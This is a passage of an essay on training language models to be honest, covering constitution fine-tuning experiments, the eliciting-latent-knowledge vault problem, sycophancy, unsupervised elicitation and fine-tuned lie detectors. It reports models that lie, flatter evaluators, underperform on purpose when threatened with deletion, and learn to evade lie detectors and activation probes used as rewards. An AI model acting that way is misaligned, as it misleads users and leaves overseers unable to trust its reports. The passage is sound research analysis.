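Han argues in the opposite direction, from machines to people. Early AI systems followed rules that engineers wrote by hand, such as a rule for diagnosing diabetes from a patient's blood sugar and weight loss. These systems worked well on clearly defined problems but badly on irregular ones. Neural networks learn patterns from examples instead, and Han cites studies in which they did better than rule-based systems at diagnosis, language processing and conversation. Since human moral life is more complicated than these tasks, Han concludes that moral education needs exemplars even more than AI does.

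Some critics argue that brains and artificial networks are too different to compare this way. Han accepts the differences but thinks the greater complexity of human morality strengthens the argument. This is reasonable up to a point, because a child is unlikely to learn kindness from rules alone if rules are not enough to teach a machine to hold a conversation.

A bigger weakness is that the argument treats examples and exemplars as the same thing. An example is any item in a training set, while an exemplar is a person we admire. Language models became fluent by training on text from all sorts of writers, including liars and cranks, so their success shows how much a learner can extract from examples in general. It does not show that admirable people make better teachers than a varied crowd, or that learners become good by studying them. The studies Han cites measured things like accuracy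 and flexibility, and a system can score well on both without being honest.

Han is aware that networks also learn bias and abusive language from their data. These failures are arguably better evidence for learning from exemplars than the successes are, because they suggest that it matters whom a learner copies.

### Copying the policy instead of the words

A person's honesty consists in how she gets from what she knows to what she says. Let $\pi$ stand for this policy, $q$ for a question, and $k$ for the speaker's knowledge. The biographer writes

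$$x = \pi(q, k_{\text{biographer}}),$$

and supervised fine-tuning trains the model to write the same $x$. But if the model is to be honest as she is, it should write

$$x = \pi(q, k_{\text{model}}).$$

The two answers can differ when she knows something the model doesn't. Applying her policy to the model's knowledge gives "I don't know" for the botanist's birthday, even though she has never written that about him.

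Zagzebski's theory already allows for this. She defines a right act as what the admirable person would think best in certain circumstances, and a speaker's circumstances include what the speaker knows. The right answer for the model is therefore the one the biographer would think best if she knew only what the model knows. Developers who copy the biographer's actual answers misapply the theory by leaving out this condition.

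A child who hears her mother say "I'm not sure, let me look it up" can usually tell, without help, that her mother is in doubt, and can recognise doubt in herself on other subjects. So she learns what to say when she is unsure, not that this particular question has no answer. Stories can teach the same lesson because they often tell the reader what a character knows before she speaks, which a list of questions and correct answers does not.

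Ordinary demonstrations don't indicate that a model should make this adjustment, but developers can make it themselves by relabelling the questions the model can't answer, as Kang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues did. The resulting examples show what an honest person with the model's knowledge would say, even if no such person exists. Li and colleagues found that admissions transferred better when the labels followed the model's apparent beliefs, which also supports this approach.

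Such examples can at best teach a model to do what an honest person would do. Aristotle's other conditions are harder to meet. One is a settled character, and a model that says "I don't know" only when an instruction allows it has not acquired anything like one. Another is choosing honesty for its own sake, and none of the training methods so far addresses whether a model could do that.

### Training on a virtue-ethics constitution

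Another approach is to describe a good character in writing and have a model produce the demonstrations. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this with four characters in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*. They wanted to know whether good examples on one subject make a model behave well on others, just as training on insecure code can make a model behave badly on other subjects. If a model has inferred a persona from its examples, the character in those examples should show up elsewhere too.

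They started with Mistral 7B, a small open model, and fine-tuned it to follow instructions without any safety training. They then wrote four constitutions of ten articles each:

- The virtue constitution, based on the *Nicomachean Ethics*, describes an agent that uses its own judgement and cares about truth, proportion and justice.
- The consequentialist constitution judges actions by their results.
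- The deontological constitution sets duties and prohibitions that hold whatever the results.
- The subordinate constitution tells the agent to accept human authority over its goals. Its source is Aristotle's notorious account of the "natural slave".

For each harmful request, such as how to ruin a colleague's reputation, the small model wrote a reply. A much larger model, Hermes 3 405B, criticised and revised the reply over several rounds to fit one of the constitutions. All four versions ended in refusals, but with different reasons. For example, the consequentialist reply warned of harm to the whole team, while the virtue reply appealed to "my principles of honesty and integrity".

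The researchers trained three models for each constitution, using 500 ordinary helpful examples and 500 revised replies each time. The revised replies covered many kinds of harmful request for one model, only harassment for another, and only illegal acts for the third. They then sent every model 240 harmful requests, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether it had complied. These are the shares of harmful responses:

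| Constitution | Trained on many kinds of request | Trained on harassment only | Trained on illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 92.1% | – | – |
| Virtue | 4.4% | 22.0% | 9.5% |
| Deontological | 6.3% | 22.8% | 10.2% |
| Consequentialist | 7.8% | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| Subordinate | 15.8% | 35.8% | 19.4% |

Narrow training affected the model's behavior even on subjects that the researchers had filtered out of the training data. After training only on the subject of illegal acts, the virtue model complied with 13.3% of requests for misinformation, compared with 90.7% for the starting model.

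The advantage of the virtue constitution is less certain. It did best when the training data covered many kinds of request, but the consequentialist constitution did better after training on harassment alone. Each figure comes from one trained copy of one small model, so a different random seed might change the order. No version was trained on plain refusals without a constitution, so it is hard to say how much any of the four constitutions added.

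To see whether the models had taken on different characters, the researchers asked them whether they would endorse 360 statements typical of the four outlooks. These are the rates of agreement after training on many kinds of request:

| Constitution | Duty-based statements | Utilitarian statements | Virtue-ethics statements | Deference to authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 63% | 61% | 93% | 57% |
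| Virtue | 69% | 59% | 90% | 45% |
| Deontological | 63% | 16% | 80% | 53% |
| Consequentialist | 13% | 82% | 72% | 43% |
| Subordinate | 30% | 25% | 42% | 33% |

The consequentialist model learned a general moral outlook from the reasons it gave for refusing requests. The deontological model's agreement with duty-based statements didn't rise here, but it rose to about 95% after narrow training. These shifts are good evidence that the examples conveyed more than a habit of refusing. The virtue constitution provides no such evidence, because the starting model already agreed with nearly all the virtue-ethics statements. The subordinate model mostly hedged, so its low agreement doesn't mean it rejected authority.

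The experiment provides little evidence about honesty. The virtue constitution is the only one with an article on truth, under which the model should present information only so far as it judges it accurate and should mark the limits of its knowledge. A model would have to learn a policy close to this from an honest person. But the researchers applied the constitutions only to harmful requests, where the model has to decide whether to help and rarely has to say how sure it is of a fact. Hermes is also more than 50 times the size of the model it was teaching, so its replies could contain facts that the smaller model had never learned.

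Neither test measured honesty. One of the virtue-ethics statements is about striving to develop virtues such as honesty, and a dishonest model can agree with it as easily as an honest one. The starting model agreed with 93% of the virtue-ethics statements but gave harmful responses to 92% of the harmful requests, so its stated values predicted its behavior very poorly.

The misinformation requests come closest to testing honesty. After training on many kinds of request, the virtue model complied with 4.1% of them, the deontological model with 3.0% and the subordinate model with 24.1%. But a model can refuse to write propaganda and still make up a birthday when a user asks for one. Testing whether the virtue constitution made the model more honest would require asking it questions it can't answer and checking whether it acknowledges the limits of its knowledge, as the constitution says it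 should.

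## Why it is hard to train for the honesty people would endorse

Suppose someone looking for a flat asks an assistant whether the building has had problems with damp. The assistant has read two survey reports, one from March that found no damp and one from June that found damp behind the kitchen wall. It replies, "A surveyor checked in March and found no damp." The user rates the answer highly because it is polite, specific and true, but would rate it much lower if they knew about the June report.

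Endorsed honesty is the standard of honesty that people relying on a model would approve of on reflection if they knew what the model knew. In the renter's case, it depends on what she would think of the answer after also reading the June report. Developers can't train on that judgment because she rates the answer based only on the words she can see.

The standard depends on what people would endorse, so a model can meet it without aiming to be honest. An assistant that mentions the June report only because such answers score well is not acting from virtue in Aristotle's sense, but the renter still learns about the damp. However, the same assistant will omit the report wherever leaving it out scores better.

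### Two policies that fit the same labels

Paul Christiano, founder of the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), described the training problem in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021). He imagined a system that learns both to do a task, such as making money, and to answer questions about the world. People supply the training answers, but only to questions they can answer reliably. If the system buys a share because it expects a merger, the developers want it to report the expected merger when they ask why. Training might produce a system that does this, or one that predicts how a person would answer. Both would do well on the training questions, but only the first would be useful on questions that people can't answer.

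*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with a story about a vault. An AI system guards a diamond by choosing actions too complicated for people to follow. It predicts what the camera will show, and a component called the reporter answers questions about what is happening. Suppose a thief tampers with the camera and takes the diamond. The system has to represent the tampering to predict the picture correctly, but people watching the video see a diamond on its pedestal.

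An honest reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, puts what the system has represented into human terms and answers that the diamond is gone. Another reporter, which they call the human simulator, predicts what a person watching the video would believe and answers that the diamond is safe.

More careful evaluators would not close this gap. In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, a follow-up to his first post, Christiano writes the answer of an ideal evaluator as

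$$\text{Answer}\big(q,\ P(s \mid O(s)=\omega)\big),$$

where $q$ is the question, $s$ is a possible state of the world, and $O(s)=\omega$ means that this state would produce the observations $\omega$. Even someone who reasons perfectly from the video can't use information that the video doesn't contain.

Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. Suppose people label 1,000 training questions and get 50 wrong, always because the video misled them:

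| Reporter | Matches among 950 correct labels | Matches among 50 wrong labels | Total | Answer when tampering fools people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 950 | 0 | 950 | "The diamond is gone" |
| Human simulator | 950 | 50 | 1,000 | "The diamond is safe" |

Training rewards agreement with the labels, so it favours the human simulator, but only if the labelling errors are predictable. If the 50 errors were random slips, the simulator could not reproduce them, and both reporters would match about 950 labels. Correcting all 50 errors would only make them tie at 1,000, and training might then produce either one.

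Even correct labels can favour the simulator if the system has to reproduce a person's exact words. A reader of Christiano's first post pointed out that a correct answer can be worded in many ways, and that predicting which wording a person would choose takes a good understanding of how people think. Christiano replied that he hoped to avoid this by penalising only answers that were unambiguously worse than others, but thought the proposal still had many problems.

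### Whether honesty is the simpler policy

Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, and honesty might be the simpler pattern, because the direct translator needs something like a dictionary from the system's concepts to ours, while the human simulator needs a model of how people reason.

A rough calculation shows how much simpler the translator has to be. Suppose training picks the policy with the shortest total description, which includes the policy itself and a list of the labels it gets wrong. If the translator's answers differ from 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no labels, listing those 50 takes about 280 bits, so training picks the translator only if its own description is more than 280 bits shorter than the simulator's. With a million labels and the same error rate, the list takes about 286,000 bits, while the two policies are as long as before. Collecting more labels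 of the same quality can therefore favour the simulator. Real training doesn't count bits like this, but fitting a systematic error also helps more there when the error recurs more often.

Christiano and colleagues gave a counterexample that holds even with perfect labels. If the system represents a room as a vast number of atoms, the translator needs a long, complicated rule to count the people in it. The simulator's model of a person stays the same length however complicated the system becomes. A system that already predicts people as part of its task could reuse that ability to predict their answers.

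They thought limiting the reporter's computing time was more promising. The translator can look up conclusions the system has already reached, while the simulator has to reason through the evidence again as a person would. This helps only if the training questions require enough difficult reasoning to make simulation slow. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe another idea, rewarding reporters for more varied answers. But a dishonest reporter could earn that reward by choosing at random among the stories that fit the video.

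The experimental evidence is more encouraging. *Weak-to-strong generalization* means training a strong model (the student) on labels from a weaker one (the supervisor) in the hope that the student will do better than the supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) reports that larger students agreed with their supervisor's errors less often than smaller students did, even though they were trained to imitate the supervisor and had more capacity to do so. But students seemed to improve more on their supervisors when the errors were harder to imitate. A model that has read a lot of human writing may find human errors easy to imitate, so the result may not carry over to human labels.

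Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* that sycophancy is a simple rule that fits many flawed labels at once. They propose describing the evaluator, including its weaknesses, in each training prompt, and then describing a better evaluator when people use the model. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judged whether a user had added two one-digit numbers correctly. It earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and $s$ points for accepting one. During training, $s$ varied between 0.5 and 1.5, and the prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was. In the final test, the prompt described an evaluator that was not suggestible at all.

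| Description of the evaluator in training | Rate of wrongly agreeing with the user | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled, so usually wrong | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The correct descriptions helped on average, but the model stayed sycophantic in three of nine runs. The task was also easier than the vault problem, because rejecting a wrong answer already earned more reward than accepting it whenever $s$ was below 1. The model had therefore seen many cases in which honesty was rewarded. If no evaluator can detect the tampering, the training data contain no such cases.

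Training models to confess runs into the same limit. *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a comment on OpenAI's work, agrees that honesty is the easier policy for current models because they are bad at predicting which falsehoods will go undetected. But it questions whether this will last. If a future model knows exactly which problems people would miss and confesses to nothing serious, checking its confession is as hard as checking the original work.

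### Consistency and transfer from easy questions

True statements agree with each other, so developers might look for consistent answers instead of relying on human labels. One method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a probe on a model's activations for the same question followed by "Yes" and by "No". If the probe gives these two versions the probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true, its loss is

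$$\big(p^+ - (1-p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2 .$$

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second requires the probe to be confident. A probe that detects the truth has a loss of zero, since it gives 1 to the right answer and 0 to the wrong one, but so does a probe that detects what most people would believe. Which probe training finds therefore depends on which feature stands out more in the activations.

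*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a failure of a related method, which searches for labels that a model finds logically consistent and easy to predict from each other. The researchers imagined a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun and asked the model which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's idea of a good poem favored mentioning the sun. Truth is surely more prominent in a model than this preference, but other things may be more prominent than truth.

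Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this with pretrained Llama models. They took school mathematics problems, each with one right and one wrong solution, and added a note that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to one solution instead usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. Agreement, which resembles what a human simulator would track, therefore affected accuracy most.

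Another test used political statements that had a fact-check rating and an unrelated party leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was true, almost every method produced labels that matched the party leaning better than the fact-check rating.

Consistency between situations might be harder to fake. Christiano and colleagues suggested comparing two nearly identical scenes in which the tampering is visible in only one. A human simulator would report the tampering only where it is visible, and that difference would look suspicious. Their counterexample is a reporter that learns to "look consistent" under whatever checks people can apply. They considered this argument far from conclusive, and Christiano put the chance that the whole problem can be solved in the worst case at about 50%.

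Developers could also train on easy questions, where people's labels are reliable, and hope the model answers hard ones in the same way. Christiano wrote in 2021 that many optimistic machine learning researchers expected some version of this to work. But both reporters give the same answers to easy questions, so those labels can't determine which one the model learns.

Canavan and colleagues also tested this idea, by training a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger and then applying it to harder tasks. The probe distinguished malicious computer commands from safe ones with an AUROC of 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters, but only 0.67 on one with 8 billion. The probe also followed party leaning when the prompt asked about facts. Combining easy labels with consistency helped only sometimes.

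None of the methods identified questions without a right answer, either. The researchers mixed mathematics solutions with statements of political values, which should have received scores near the middle of the scale. If a method gave equally confident scores to both, mathematics would account for 50% of the variation in its scores. That share never rose above 60%, even for methods that did well on the mathematics.

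These tests covered prompts and probes on older models and did not include fine-tuning. Stronger models might represent truth more prominently. But developers would need these methods most where they have no correct answers to check against, so they might not notice if a method was detecting something other than truth.

### Written standards of honesty

A developer who solved the reporter problem would still have to decide what the model should report. The renter didn't ask about every survey, and she might not want every fact the model has about the building. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) collects definitions under which she would get very different answers. Under one, a model is honest if it states nothing it doesn't believe, so it could leave out the June report. Under another, it is honest if it can express everything its internal states represent, which would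 be far more than she could read.

*Truthful AI* proposes a standard for statements rather than intentions. AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are false statements that a system should have been able to recognise as likely to be false. An outside evaluator can apply this standard without first establishing what the system believed. The paper gives several reasons for not relying on honesty alone:

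- Evaluators may be able to detect dishonesty only in certain kinds of system. Certifying just those systems could leave many developers outside the standard.
- When several AI systems work together, a falsehood may emerge even though no identifiable system said something it didn't believe.
- A system might be able to change its own beliefs temporarily. It could then state a falsehood while technically remaining honest.

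The standard works best where evaluators can settle the facts. For questions they can't settle, one suggestion in a forum discussion of *Truthful AI* is to treat overconfident statements as negligent and allow cautious ones. Stating flatly that a high minimum wage doesn't reduce employment would then be negligent, but making the same claim while noting that many people disagree would not. The objection in the discussion is that people also disagree about which claims are controversial.

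Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the character and conduct the company wants its models to have, does include intent in its definition of deception. According to the passages in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), deception means trying to create false beliefs that people haven't consented to and "wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening". This is close to endorsed honesty because it depends on what people would accept if they knew more. Under the constitution, Claude should also be forthright, which means volunteering information it reasonably concludes a user would want, unless other considerations outweigh this.

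The two standards differ most on the renter's question about damp. The table applies the formula for truthfulness in *Truthful AI*, which requires every statement to be true, and the constitution's passages on honesty to three cases:

| Case | Every statement must be true | Claude's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant mentions the March survey and leaves out the June one | Allowed, because the statement is true | Deceptive, if the assistant is trying to make her believe there is no damp |
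| She asks only about the rent, and the assistant knows about the damp | Allowed, because it has said nothing false | It should tell her if she would want to know, unless something outweighs this |
| She asks for a short story in which a letting agent lies about damp | Allowed, because the assistant isn't asserting the agent's lines | Allowed, because she asked for fiction and isn't misled |

I think most renters would prefer the constitution's answers in the first two cases. But a standard based on what people would endorse has to deal with their disagreements. The constitution notes that many people accept white lies, such as saying you love a gift you dislike, yet it asks Claude to avoid falsehoods even when the truth is unwelcome. Some people who rely on a model might prefer the white lie, even after thinking about it. Others might not want to hear a frightening medical statistic unless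 they ask for it.

The three cases also differ in how easily a rater could label them. The request for fiction is in the prompt, so the rater can see that the agent's lies are part of a story. The rater needs the June report to recognise that the answer about damp is misleading. Silence is hardest to judge, because the rater would need to know all the relevant information the model had but didn't mention.

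Developers could get reliable labels for some of these cases by putting both surveys in the prompt and showing them to the raters. The model would then learn to mention inconvenient facts that the raters can also see. Whether it would also mention facts that only it has learned again depends on whether the training transfers from easy cases to hard ones. A written standard describes the behaviour developers want, but to reward that behaviour they still need evidence of what the model knows.

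### Whether a lie detector could supply the label

A detector that recognised when a model was saying something it didn't believe could supply this evidence, at least for outright lies. It would help less with the March survey or with silence, because neither requires the model to state anything false.

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (August 2026), Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues tried to build such a detector. Earlier detectors had often failed on new kinds of lies, perhaps because they had learned from lies written by people or other models. The researchers therefore collected about 200,000 labelled examples from open models in 12 settings. Like Ren and colleagues, they looked for cases where a model under pressure contradicted the answer it gave without pressure. For example, a chess program that could identify the best move chose a worse one after its prompt said that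 too high a rating would lead to its deletion.

They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models from Google to say whether they had lied, using half of the kinds of lie for training and the other half for testing. Each model judged its own transcripts, so the comparison between Gemma and Qwen is only approximate:

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, prompt only | 0.46–0.80, depending on the lie and the prompt |
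| Fine-tuned Gemma, kinds of lie in the training data | 0.95 |
| Fine-tuned Gemma, new kinds of lie | 0.70–0.75 |
| Qwen3-235B, prompt only | 0.98–0.99 |

Fine-tuning was barely better than asking the model at detecting new kinds of lie. More varied training data did not help. A detector trained on one false claim of inability worked fairly well on another, but detectors trained on other kinds of lie almost never caught deliberate underperformance. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the detectors had learned the surface form of each setting rather than anything common to lying.

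The large Qwen model did much better without extra training. This is encouraging, but in many of these transcripts the prompt contains the pressure to lie, such as a threat of deletion, which makes the lie easier to recognise. It is much less clear that asking would work when the conversation shows no motive to lie.

The labels are another weak point, since GPT-5 changed about a quarter of them when it reviewed them with access to the correct answers. In some settings, the model may not have been lying. For example, when the researchers marked a wrong option with a star, models often chose it and gave a reason that didn't mention the star. They may have had no access to the real cause of their choice, in which case training could not teach them to report it. And if a model's representation of the facts shifts with its role, its neutral answer is a poor guide to what it believed while playing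 a company spokesman.

You would expect an AUROC of roughly 0.73 from a detector that catches two thirds of lies and wrongly flags one third of honest answers. If 60 of 1,000 answers are lies, it flags 40 of them along with about 313 honest answers, so only about 11% of its flags are correct. It mislabels about a third of all the answers, compared with 5% in the vault example. A stricter cutoff would reduce false alarms but miss more lies.

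Using the detector's verdict as a training signal creates a further problem, because the model learns from its mistakes. Suppose a lie earns the model $g$ more points than an honest answer, a flag costs $k$ points, the detector flags a share $h$ of such lies, and it flags a share $f$ of honest answers. Lying then pays whenever

$$g > k(h-f).$$

With $g=1$, $k=2$ and $f=0.1$, consider one kind of lie that the detector catches 90% of the time and another that it catches 40% of the time:

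| Detection rate $h$ | Expected extra penalty for lying | Does the lie pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.6 | No |
| 40% | 0.6 | Yes |
| 10% | 0 | Yes |

Training would remove the lies that the detector usually catches and keep the others. If the model had told 50 lies of each of the first two kinds, the number of lies flagged would fall from 65 to 20, and the developers might greatly overestimate how much more honest it had become. Doubling the penalty to 4 would also deter the lies with a 40% detection rate. But no penalty can deter a lie that the detector flags no more often than an honest answer, as in the table's last row. Detectors trained on other lies flagged deliberate underperformance only slightly more often than honest answers.

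A larger penalty also more strongly discourages honest answers that look like lies. Some of the detectors seem to have learned to flag claims of inability, so a model trained against them could lose points for truthfully saying it can't do something. It might then learn to claim abilities it doesn't have.

A probe that reads activations has the same weakness once it becomes part of the reward. The probe that still ranked answers correctly in the bluffing Datalog models was not used to train them. If it had been, the models could have earned the reward either by answering honestly or by changing their activations so that the probe no longer detected a bluff.

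Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the detector out of training and using it only to test finished models. A model then gets no direct reward for evading the detector. The protection weakens each time developers discard a model that fails and train another, because a model that lies undetectably passes the test as easily as an honest one.
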